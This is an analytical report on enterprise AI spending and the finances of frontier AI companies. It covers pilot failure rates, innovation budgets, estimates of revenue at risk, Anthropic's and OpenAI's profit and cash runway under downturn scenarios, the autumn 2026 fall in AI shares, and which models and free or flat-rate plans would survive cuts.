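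The AI company may not know that a trial is going on. According to Tully and colleagues, businesses buy 76% of their AI tools ready-made and build the rest. If the insurers buy their agent from a software firm that buys tokens from the AI company, the AI company sees only the software firm as a customer. When the six insurers leave, the software firm's bill grows more slowly.

Employees start using some tools without a formal pilot, and the company signs a contract later. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications begins this way, compared with 7% for ordinary software. A company that already has hundreds of regular users when it signs is less likely to be experimenting.

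### Which budget pays

Two venture firms have asked buyers which budget pays for AI, with very different results. Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies with 50 or more employees in the autumn of 2024 and found that 60% of generative AI spending came from innovation budgets. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that innovation budgets supplied 7% of spending on language models in May 2025, down from a quarter a year earlier.

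Timing can't explain the gap, because Menlo ran its survey between Andreessen Horowitz's two. The firms asked different people about different categories of spending. Menlo included smaller companies, which may have been at an earlier stage.

It is also unclear whether the 7% is a share of companies or of dollars. The trade site Cloud Wars describes it as the share of companies that fund AI from an innovation budget, down from 24%, and adds that 39% now use central IT budgets, up from 28%. If that reading is right, the share of dollars coming from innovation budgets is probably below 7%, since companies that have got past trials tend to spend more.

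Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and Menlo invests in Anthropic, so both gain if AI spending looks permanent. That is a reason to be more sceptical of Andreessen Horowitz's 7% than of Menlo's 60%, which does little for the value of Menlo's investments. But the 60% is from 2024, and Menlo estimates that business spending on generative AI grew from $11.5 billion that year to $37 billion in 2025. If innovation budgets paid for 60% of the 2024 total, or $6.9 billion, and then stayed the same size, they paid for 19% of the 2025 total. They would have had to more than triple to keep their share.

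Neither firm's later report gives a new figure for innovation budgets. The closest evidence is *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), a survey of 150 senior decision-makers by Madrona, another venture firm. In it, 45% said their companies have a separate budget line for AI, roughly a fifth said they had moved money to AI from hiring, and a fifth said they had moved it from other software. Madrona takes the separate line as a sign that AI is no longer an innovation experiment. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a company can also pay for pilots out of an AI budget and shrink that budget the next year.

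### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on failed pilots comes from a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT's Media Lab that develops technology for AI agents. The report concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI and that only 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value", according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). It contributed to a fall in technology shares that August. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) argued that traders had misread the report and that it attributed the failures mostly to how companies used the tools.

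The NANDA researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders, according to PPC Land. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) notes that the 95% includes companies that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations in the report, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use. On those figures, a quarter of the companies that ran a pilot succeeded.

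The bar for success was also high, since a tool had to have a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit within six months. One that broke even, or had that effect only in the eighth month, counted as a failure. The sample was small too, and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

The report's other results are hard to reconcile with the 95% figure. Kahn writes that tools bought from outside succeeded 67% of the time and tools built in-house a third as often, or about 22%. No mix of the two could produce an average success rate of 5%. *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, from the venture firm Wing VC, notes that the researchers asked how many pilots each company had launched and how many it had deployed at scale. Those questions match neither the published chart nor the various versions of the headline.

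Wiblin adds that all four authors worked on the kind of agent technology the report recommends, though Kahn saw no sign that this had skewed the results. Digital Today reports that Andreessen Horowitz also disputed the MIT figure, citing its own data and conversations with executives, and notes that the firm benefits if AI does well.

Wiblin calls a 25% success rate very impressive, but that figure is as uncertain as the 5% figure because it rests on about ten companies that had run a pilot. The study is also a poor guide to AI companies' revenue because it measured custom tools and left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, which staff at more than 90% of the companies used regularly.

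### Larger surveys of abandoned projects

S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 managers and professionals in North America and Europe about their AI projects. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before putting them into use rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average company scrapped 46% of its projects between the first working test and broad adoption. S&P did the fieldwork in late 2024 (later note, S&P Global 2025), before Anthropic released Claude Code, so these projects used models from 2024 or earlier.

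The 2026 edition suggests an improvement. Companies had ended 26% of the AI initiatives they began in the previous twelve months, according to S&P Global (2026). Utilities and oil and gas companies had ended 34% of theirs, including 9% that they shut down after deployment. Another 37% of these companies' initiatives were running and delivering value, and the remaining 29% fell into neither group.

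But the fall from 46% to 26% is partly due to how the question was asked. A project begun in the past year has had less time to fail, and one that is stuck has not been cancelled. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026), S&P's podcast on the results, describes many projects staying in limited use. Such projects bring the AI company a little revenue for a long time, as with the three insurers that kept their agent in one office.

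In July 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first test by the end of 2025. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the share at 50% or more. In a Gartner (2026) survey, 782 IT infrastructure managers reported that 28% of their AI projects fully met expectations and 20% failed outright, so about half did neither.

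Madrona asked the 150 decision-makers it surveyed what share of their pilots had gone into production, meaning regular use, over the past twelve months. The share was less than half at 83% of the companies, less than a quarter at more than a third of them, and more than three-quarters at only 1%. Using the midpoint of each range gives an average of about a third, and the average can't have been much more than 46%. Some of the remaining two-thirds or so were probably still running as pilots.

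The consulting firm Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 leaders, found a similar pattern. Only 25% had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production, but 54% expected to do so within three to six months. That expectation looks optimistic compared with Madrona's results from later in the year, though the two firms surveyed different people.

High failure rates are normal for business software. Tully and colleagues at Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers and found that once a company has committed to exploring a product, 47% of AI deals reach production, compared with 25% for ordinary software. This somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because they surveyed only companies that were already using AI. Still, if half of AI pilots fail, that alone would not distinguish AI from products that sell well for decades.

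### Plans to spend more

Companies plan to spend more on AI even though many of their projects fail. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents between January and April and found that 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or put AI first. Even so, 85% of department heads planned to spend more on it in 2026. About 11% of organisations did not know what their departments had spent the year before. In Madrona's survey, 74% of companies planned to increase their AI budgets over the next twelve months and 1% planned to cut them.

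Other surveys have found higher adoption. TechInformed compares Gartner's 22% with a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 44% of whom said AI was scaling across their company. The two firms defined scaling differently and surveyed different kinds of organisation. Wing VC's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which drew on 181 chief-level technology and data executives, found that 56% of large companies had AI agents in production.

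In the McKinsey survey, only 37% of respondents said AI had added to their company's earnings, little changed from a year earlier. Executives who see no gain may eventually cut spending. Fair Play Talks reports that nearly 70% of 2,850 leaders surveyed by the employment company G-P were ready to scale back AI budgets in 2026 if projects did not produce measurable results.

The G-P result is compatible with Madrona's 1%, because executives can plan an increase while threatening to cancel it. So far, their plans have predicted spending better than their threats. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), an Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 executives, found that large companies had expected to spend an average of $3.9 million on AI applications and spent nearly $6 million. They spent an average of about $7 million on language models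 and expected to spend $11.6 million the following year. But all the executives worked at companies that were actively deploying AI, and the firm warns that its sample may over-represent the most advanced companies.

### What customers have done

Purchases are better evidence than stated plans. Wang and colleagues compare their survey with the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies. Around 85% of the panel used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, whose share was rising. Such widespread use rules out a general retreat from AI by the start of 2026, but these figures don't show how much each company spent or why.

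According to Rijo, Anthropic's prospectus shows that about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion, and that more than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million. The other 10,000 or so each paid less than $1 million, or at most about $10 billion together, so customers above $1 million supplied at least $16 billion, or 46% of Anthropic's revenue for the year.

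Few companies would spend $1 million a year on a single trial, so most of that money probably pays for regular use. But a very large customer may run dozens of pilots within one account, and some of the buyers are start-ups that build their own products on Claude.

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% also shows that its older customers, as a group, have moved far beyond trial spending. If Anthropic bases the figure on quarterly sales, $4.5 billion of its third-quarter revenue, or only 27%, came from customers who had joined within the past year. Many of these newer customers may not yet have decided whether to continue after a trial, but some will have started with a full contract.

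### What fast growth hides

Net revenue retention can be 900% even if most customers cancel. Suppose an AI company had 100 customers a year ago that paid $1 million each. If 60 of them leave and the other 40 now pay $22.5 million each, revenue from the original 100 rises from $100 million to $900 million, and net revenue retention is 900%.

Net revenue retention also excludes customers who came and went within the year. A company that started a pilot in January 2026 and ended it in June doesn't affect the September figure, because it wasn't paying a year earlier and isn't paying now. Gross retention would be more informative, because it counts what last year's customers still pay but leaves out any increases. In the example it would be 40%.

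Rapid growth can also hide how many pilots will fail. If the number of new pilots doubles every quarter and each lasts nine months, seven-eighths of all the pilots ever started are still running. Even if half of all pilots are eventually cancelled, only a sixteenth have been cancelled so far. Once the number of new pilots grows more slowly, the cancelled share rises toward half and revenue growth slows, even though pilots are no more likely to fail than before.

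The same bias affects the surveys. Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz both chose respondents from companies that were using AI, so companies that tried it and gave up are missing. S&P's figures on abandoned projects are less affected, because a company that has cancelled most of its projects can still answer the survey. This is one reason to give S&P more weight than the venture firms when estimating how many pilots end.

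### An estimate of the revenue at risk

No frontier AI company appears to publish the share of its revenue that comes from pilots. Anthropic reports revenue by customer size and billing type, but neither breakdown separates trials from regular use.

An outsider can roughly estimate the revenue at risk by multiplying the share of revenue that comes from experimental budgets by the share of that spending customers will cancel. If experimental budgets supply 7% to 25% of revenue and customers cancel 40% to 95% of that spending, 3% to 24% of revenue is at risk. But the 95% comes from counting companies that never ran a pilot, and S&P's latest figure is well below 40%. The table uses better-supported inputs.

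| Case | Experimental share | Share cancelled | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest survey figures | 7% | 26% | 2% |
| Low share, many failures | 7% | 67% | 5% |
| Innovation budgets unchanged since 2024 | 19% | 50% | 10% |
| High share, many failures | 25% | 75% | 19% |

The 7% and 25% are Andreessen Horowitz's figures for 2025 and 2024, and the 19% is calculated from Menlo's spending totals. The cancellation rates come from S&P's 2026 survey (26%), Gartner (50%), Madrona's midpoint estimate (67%) and Wiblin's reading of the NANDA report (75%). In the worst case, combining Menlo's original 60% with the 75% cancellation rate would put 45% of revenue at risk, but only if experimental budgets had grown as fast as everything else since 2024. That is unlikely, because Anthropic's revenue has multiplied since then, largely through existing customers spending more.

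The true figure is probably nearer to 5% than to 19%, mainly because the surveys count projects, not dollars. Suppose the software company with the $3 million coding agent also runs 20 pilots that cost $25,000 each. If it cancels 15 of them, 75% of its pilots have failed, but it has cut only $375,000 from its $3.5 million bill, or 11%. The projects that companies drop early are usually small, and the ones that succeed get much bigger.

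AI companies can also lose revenue that the surveys on innovation budgets would not count as experimental spending. Gartner found that rising costs end some projects that work well technically, because a tool that looks cheap in a test can become very expensive with thousands of users. The energy companies that S&P surveyed shut down 9% of their initiatives after deployment. One such cancellation can cost an AI company more than dozens of failed pilots.

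Five percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year is $3.4 billion a year, or about $850 million a quarter. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so it could have lost $850 million of revenue without outsiders noticing. The 5% estimate applies to sales to businesses, so a company that sells more to consumers, as OpenAI does, gets a smaller share of its total revenue from pilots.

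The estimate also assumes that customers judge each pilot on its merits. If companies froze their experimental budgets, they would end promising pilots along with failing ones, putting the whole experimental share of revenue (7% to 25%) at risk. The AI companies would also lose future growth from pilots that expand. The insurer that went on to spend $400,000 a month, for example, began with a $20,000 trial.

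### Cutting back on tools in daily use

Spending on established tools is less tentative than spending on trials, but companies can still reduce it. According to McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, a summary of a July 2026 article, 62% of organisations had moved beyond experimentation and 93% of respondents were exceeding their AI budgets. Such widespread overspending is a sign of strong demand but also gives finance directors a reason to intervene.

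The research firm Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back on Claude Code because of its usage costs, and advises buyers to resist long-term contracts. In July, S&P Global (2026) noted that well-known technology companies had quickly exhausted their annual AI budgets, which raised concern about spending fatigue. Neither source gives amounts, so it is hard to tell whether these are isolated cases.

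McKinsey estimates that organisations could cut their AI costs by 20% to 30% through better management. If the customers that supply 74% of Anthropic's revenue all made these cuts, and spent none of the savings on more AI, Anthropic would lose 15% to 22% of its revenue, three to four times the likely loss from pilots.

Customers have so far spent more on AI when it became cheaper. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter despite its price cuts. McKinsey itself recommends that companies put their savings into more valuable uses of AI, and some of that money would return to the same sellers.

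It might not return to the same seller, however. Wang and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that 81% of large companies use three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before, so most already have an alternative. Their 2025 survey also found that switching had become harder, because companies write long instructions and checks for their agents and tune them to one model. A company with many agents in regular use is therefore less likely to leave suddenly than one still running trials, but it can send each new task to whichever model is cheapest.

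## What a fall in investment would do to profits and cash

A downturn in AI could start with customers or with investors. If customers spent less on AI models, the companies' profits would fall or their losses would grow. If investors and lenders stopped supplying money, a company that spends more than it takes in would eventually run out of cash. Anthropic is more exposed to a fall in customer spending, and OpenAI is more exposed to a loss of funding.

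A fall in customer spending and a fall in investment could each cause the other. When customers cut back, investors expect less growth and pay less for shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), which is 17.5 times the $80 billion of annualised revenue that Sacra estimates for October. At the same multiple, a 20% fall in revenue would take $280 billion off Anthropic's value, and the multiple would probably fall too. Google could also hold back part of the money it has promised if Anthropic missed its revenue targets.

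When investors pull back, start-ups that buy tokens with venture capital have less to spend, and established companies whose shares have fallen look for budgets to cut, often starting with pilot projects. An AI company that has been selling below its full costs may have to raise prices or limit its free service, which drives away some users.

### If customers cut back

If Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had been 15% lower and its costs the same, its adjusted operating profit would have become a loss of about $80 million. The actual profit, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, was $2.463 billion on revenue of $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is a margin of 14.5%, which the company rounds to 15%. With 20% less revenue and the same costs, Anthropic would have lost about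 $0.9 billion, a margin of about −7%.

Some costs would fall with sales, and Anthropic could choose to cut others. The table gives its adjusted result for the quarter, in billions of dollars and as a share of the remaining revenue.

| Revenue lost | All costs fixed | Serving costs fall with sales | Research compute also cut by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.1 (−1%) | 0.3 (2%) | 2.1 (15%) |
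| 20% | −0.9 (−7%) | −0.4 (−3%) | 1.4 (10%) |
| 30% | −2.6 (−22%) | −1.9 (−16%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| 50% | −6.0 (−71%) | −4.7 (−56%) | −2.9 (−34%) |

The last two columns assume that serving took 15% of revenue, as it did in the first half of the year, and that the other $7.3 billion of compute went to research. Each lost dollar of sales then saves only 15 cents, so the profit disappears after a 17% loss of revenue instead of 14.5%. A high gross margin makes growth very profitable, but a company with one saves little when customers leave. OpenAI, with a gross margin of 39% early in the year, could save up to 61 cents for each dollar of revenue it lost.

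Anthropic would save a little more on sales through other companies' clouds, because it would no longer owe them their share. If that share averages 8% of all revenue, the break-even point moves to a loss of about 19%.

Cutting research compute helps far more, because Anthropic spends nearly three times as much on it as on serving. If it cut a quarter of its research compute, it could lose 30% of its revenue and still break even on the adjusted measure, though it might later lose customers because its models were weaker.

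The effect on profits and cash also depends on why revenue falls. If customers use fewer tokens, Anthropic needs fewer chips to serve them. But if it cuts prices by 20% and usage stays the same, it needs just as many chips, and the first column applies for as long as the lower prices last. Kahn reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lower token prices as a risk.

Anthropic's pay in shares came to $1.07 billion in the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). If that counts as a cost, a smaller fall in revenue, of 8%, would have removed the profit. Cancelled pilots alone might reduce revenue by about 5%, which would be much of that fall.

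A similar fall in sales would change OpenAI's results less, because its losses already exceed its revenue. With 20% less revenue, its adjusted loss for the third quarter would have risen from $10.9 billion to at most $12.9 billion.

### How quickly growth could fill the gap

A company that loses 20% of its revenue has to grow by 25% to recover it. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace the recovery would take less than eight weeks. Growth has since slowed. By Sacra's figures, annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in three months, and at that pace the recovery would take a little over three months. A single loss of 20% would therefore hurt the company's results for a quarter or two.

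That assumes the remaining customers keep increasing their spending as fast as before, which is doubtful in a downturn. It also assumes that costs stay the same, and Anthropic's won't. Its commitments for the year from October 2026 average $17.7 billion a quarter, compared with the $9.9 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter. If its other costs stay at $4.6 billion a quarter, it will need revenue of about $22.3 billion a quarter to break even on the adjusted measure. That is 32% more than it earned in the third quarter and 11% more than its October rate.

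So Anthropic could start losing money without losing any customers, because it has bought capacity for the customers it expects next year. If revenue stayed at October's rate of $20 billion a quarter, the adjusted loss would average about $2.3 billion a quarter. This estimate is rough, because payments don't always fall in the same quarter as the expense and some of them may be for equipment.

### If investors and lenders stop supplying money

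Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra breaks this down into $95.6 billion of cash, $36.3 billion of short-term investments and $14.8 billion that Anthropic could still borrow under a credit agreement. In the filing that reported these amounts, Anthropic put its commitments for the following twelve months at $69.8 billion, which it raised to $70.7 billion a week later. Anthropic could have paid these commitments twice without any income from customers.

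In November Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees. Its part of the share sale brought in $91.6 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The $81.3 billion that news reports gave for the share sale was the value of the shares first offered, before the banks used their option to buy more. Adding the $117.6 billion to Anthropic's September cash and investments gives about $250 billion.

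How long that would last depends on revenue. The estimates below assume that Anthropic raises no more money, pays every commitment on schedule and keeps its non-compute costs at $18.5 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall to September 2027 | Yearly shortfall after that | Money lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | $21 billion | $68 billion | End of 2030, with $7 billion left |
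| $54 billion (20% lower) | $35 billion | $82 billion | Spring 2030 |
| $34 billion (half) | $55 billion | $102 billion | Summer 2029 |

Anthropic could therefore pay its bills for almost three years even if it immediately lost half its revenue and could not borrow. Its cash could last longer than the table shows because it can end some of the contracts early. But the table also leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. If half of that fell due by the end of 2030, the money in the first row would run out in spring 2030.

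According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute and expires thirty months after the share listing, in May 2029.

OpenAI's position is weaker because its operations use up cash. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to an article labelled as AI-generated (产经前哨, 2026, *OpenAI烧钱远超预期，1.25万亿估值的上市计划会推迟吗？*). The figure is plausible because OpenAI began the year with $40 billion and agreed a funding round of $122 billion in March.

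OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Forecasts reported in June were $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. The two-year total has therefore risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, because OpenAI is spending sooner than it planned and expects to need less in 2027.

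The lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue tripling, from $35 billion to $105 billion. OpenAI has not published what it owes over the next twelve months, but revenue of $105 billion and a cash outflow of $40 billion imply spending of about $145 billion in 2027. Suppose OpenAI uses $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and starts 2027 with $85 billion.

| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Cash used | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
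|---|---|---|
| $105 billion (its forecast) | $40 billion | $45 billion |
| $70 billion, serving costs fall with sales | $54 billion | $31 billion |
| $70 billion, no costs fall | $75 billion | $10 billion |

OpenAI could get through 2027 without new money in all three cases, but in the last one it would run out of cash early in 2028. It would have to raise money well before then, because lenders and investors offer worse terms to a company that has only a few months of cash left.

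OpenAI is already finding it difficult to raise money. It first hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reports that it had raised about $11 billion by early November, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) gives much the same total a month later. The company has put off its share listing until 2027. It also plans to borrow, but Dina reports that it has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes loans expensive.

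Part of the difficulty is the $1.25 trillion valuation, which is nearly 50% higher than what investors thought OpenAI was worth in the spring. If OpenAI uses cash as it forecast in July, it will need about $150 billion by 2030 on top of the $100 billion it has. To raise that, it would have to sell about 11% of itself at a $1.25 trillion valuation, or about 19% at half that valuation. Existing shareholders would dislike selling at the lower valuation, but it would keep the company going. OpenAI would be in danger only if too few investors wanted its shares at any reasonable price.

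### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors pulled back in the autumn. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 by 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. He cites tightening credit and declining confidence in AI spending.

Other causes had little to do with demand for AI. Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive because of a scandal, and the shares rose 30% on the day he came back. Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting, and in the midterm elections voters backed bans on new data centres. Nvidia had just raised its revenue forecast for 2027.

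Anthropic went ahead with its share sale six weeks into the fall, at $83 a share. The price briefly reached $115.10 on 19 November, the first day of trading. It closed at $88.91 the next day and fell below $83 on 24 November, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026).

Anthropic raised a record sum during a sharp fall in the market, which suggests it has good access to money, at least for now. But 22% of the sum came from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, which sell chips, memory or computing capacity to the AI industry. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these companies have a reason to keep Anthropic buying. The ordinary shareholders had a paper loss within a week, which could make them more cautious about the next share sale.

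In the same weeks, OpenAI could not complete a round a sixth as large. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations did not deserve to be within 20% of each other. Investors were still funding AI companies in November, but were choosing between them according to their results. The complete halt in investment assumed in the estimates above would be more severe, and neither company has yet been through one.

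The fall in share prices had not visibly reduced customers' spending by early December. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose through October, and OpenAI expected sales of almost $13 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $10 billion in the third. Results for the first quarter of 2027 will be better evidence, because companies that set their budgets in the autumn will spend them in the new year.

A fall in investment could lower some of the AI companies' costs. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If Anthropic paid 50% more for short-term compute than for ordinary capacity in the third quarter, paying the ordinary rate would save it about $1.7 billion a quarter, enough to offset a 10% loss of revenue. But its long-term contracts would not get cheaper, and rivals could use cheap chips to undercut its prices.

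Tight credit would also delay some of the data centres that Anthropic has promised to rent, and Anthropic pays only once a supplier delivers. Lenders already want protection when they finance Anthropic's chips. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion of the debt. If lenders came to doubt Broadcom as well, Anthropic would get less capacity and pay less.

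### Which costs can go first

Anthropic's adjusted costs in the third quarter were $14.5 billion. The table sorts them by how soon the company could reduce them.

| Cost | Third quarter of 2026 | How soon Anthropic could cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' share of sales | $1.0–1.7 billion | At once, as sales fall |
| Short-term compute | $5.0 billion | As each rental ends, mostly in the first half of 2027 |
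| Staff, marketing and administration | $2.9–3.6 billion | Over several months |
| Compute under long contracts | $4.9 billion | Hardly at all before the contracts end, in some cases not until 2033 or later |

How soon Anthropic could stop paying for short-term compute depends mainly on SpaceX, which probably supplies most of it. The SpaceX contracts require 90 days' notice and have fixed periods that run until early 2027. If customers had cut back in December 2026, Anthropic would have had to pay for much of the idle capacity through the winter, so the "all costs fixed" column is a fair guide to the first few months. By the summer of 2027, it could have cut up to half of the third quarter's compute bill.

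Stopping an experiment doesn't save money by itself, because Anthropic still pays for the chips. To cut research compute, it would end short-term rentals, which are the most expensive, and move customers' requests onto the chips it has under long contracts. Cutting research compute by 25% would mean giving up $1.8 billion of short-term capacity per quarter, a little more than a third of the total.

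This flexibility will shrink because Anthropic plans to replace short rentals with cheaper capacity of its own under long contracts. That will raise its profit in good years but make its costs harder to cut when business is weak.

A company can freeze hiring and advertising within weeks, but rebuilding its staff after layoffs is harder because dismissed researchers may join a rival. Cutting share-based pay would improve reported profits but wouldn't free up cash to pay suppliers.

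OpenAI could save quickly on marketing, which cost $5.7 billion in 2025, and on its free service, but most of the money goes to research. In the first quarter of 2026, research cost $8.6 billion and the operating loss was $9.3 billion, according to 龙. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion of cash that quarter, so halving research would have stopped the outflow if it had paid for most of that research in cash. The outflow should average about $14 billion a quarter over the rest of the year, and cutting enough to stop it would eliminate much of the company's research. OpenAI's cloud contracts could also require it to keep paying for chips it no longer used.

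### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of their other profits, so a halt in outside investment would not force them to stop spending on it. According to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to double its capital expenditure to about $180 billion after its quarterly revenue rose 18%, with strong growth in search advertising and cloud sales.

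They can also save cash by buying less equipment, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly can't do. If Alphabet halved its spending on new equipment, it would keep $90 billion in the first year, less whatever it owed on orders it couldn't cancel. Its reported profit would hardly benefit at first, because equipment worth $180 billion would still add about $36 billion a year in depreciation if its life is five years. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their capacity, and in many cases have already committed to years of payments.

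The large companies could still lose a lot of money in a downturn. Cancelled AI subscriptions would hardly affect Meta's advertising sales, but Meta could be left with data centres it didn't need. Microsoft and Google sell computing capacity to the AI companies and also bought shares in Anthropic's November sale, so their contracts and their shares would lose value at the same time.

On 25 November, when investors sold AI infrastructure shares, Oracle fell 5%, Amazon 3%, Google 2% and Microsoft 1.25%, according to Deutscher. One day of trading is weak evidence, but the order is roughly what one would expect from the companies' contracts, because Oracle is much smaller than the other three and depends on OpenAI for about $300 billion of future business.

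## Which models would stay available in a downturn

A company gains by keeping a model in service as long as the model earns more than the company would save by switching it off. The cost of training doesn't affect this decision, because switching the model off doesn't bring that money back. The savings depend on the company's contracts and on what else it could do with the chips.

### When switching a model off saves money

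Suppose Orrin, the invented company, runs an old model on ten rented servers at $24 an hour each, for a total of $2.1 million a year. Support staff cost another $0.3 million a year, and customers pay $1.5 million a year to use the model.

| Orrin's position | Gain from switching the model off | Revenue lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can end the rental | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | Switch off |
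| It has to keep paying, and nobody else wants the chips | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | Keep |
| It has to keep paying, but a newer model would earn $4 million on the same chips | $4.3 million | $1.5 million | Switch off |

AI companies were usually in the last position while chips were scarce in 2025 and 2026, but a downturn would put many of them in the middle one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $4.9 billion on compute under long contracts, while serving its customers probably cost about $2.5 billion. It could therefore have answered every request on chips it had to pay for anyway.

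Companies that own their chips have even more reason to keep them running. A server with eight B300 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, which costs $1.40 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it produces 36 million tokens an hour, the electricity costs 4 cents per million tokens, compared with 67 cents including the price of the server. An owner with idle servers is therefore better off selling tokens at 10 cents per million than not selling them.

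Training is easier to cut because a half-finished model earns nothing, and stopping training lets a company end its short-term chip rentals. Cutting it would also keep older models in service longer, since companies often retire a model to free chips for its successor.

Under this rule, some old models would still close even when chips are idle. If Orrin's customers would move to its newer model, which has spare capacity, Orrin would lose much less than $1.5 million by closing the old one. If nine in ten moved, it would lose $150,000 and save $300,000 on support.

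### Free use

Companies restrict free users first because they pay nothing. Google tightened the limits on free use of Gemini 3 because so many people were using it, according to BGR's *Google Just Nerfed Gemini's Free Tier Thanks To Gemini 3's Popularity*. In 2026 Google removed Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from the free tier of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It did this to save compute for other models, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models*.

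On 18 June, Google shut off Gemini CLI and its related coding extensions for free users and subscribers to consumer plans, as it had announced in *An important update*. Businesses with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions kept their access, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google offered users who lost access a newer tool, Antigravity, so it was partly replacing one product with another.

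Google made these cuts when it was short of chips. In a downturn, companies would be short of money instead, and their free services would probably get worse but not disappear. OpenAI could probably serve its free users on its cheapest model for less than $140 million a year, and idle chips would lower that cost further. Closing the free service would also lose the company many future subscribers.

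### Flat-rate plans

Sellers of flat-rate plans have been limiting their heaviest users since 2025. Anthropic added weekly limits on 28 August 2025 and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means $20,000 at list prices, and serving costs 30% of the list price, Anthropic spent $6,000 on that subscriber. Stropek found in *Price hike for AI coding tools* that every provider of AI coding services had tightened its limits and raised its prices.

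GitHub moved Copilot to billing by use on 1 June 2026. GitHub (2026) said it had previously absorbed much of the cost of long coding sessions. The price of the $10 plan hasn't changed, but it now includes $10 worth of tokens, so the fee works like a prepayment. GitHub also removed the option to continue on a cheaper model after the allowance runs out.

OpenAI found it harder to cut back. In October it planned to reduce the limits on its $200 plan, but after subscribers objected, it dropped the idea and doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Days later it was preparing a single allowance for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, that would exclude ordinary quick chats, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*.

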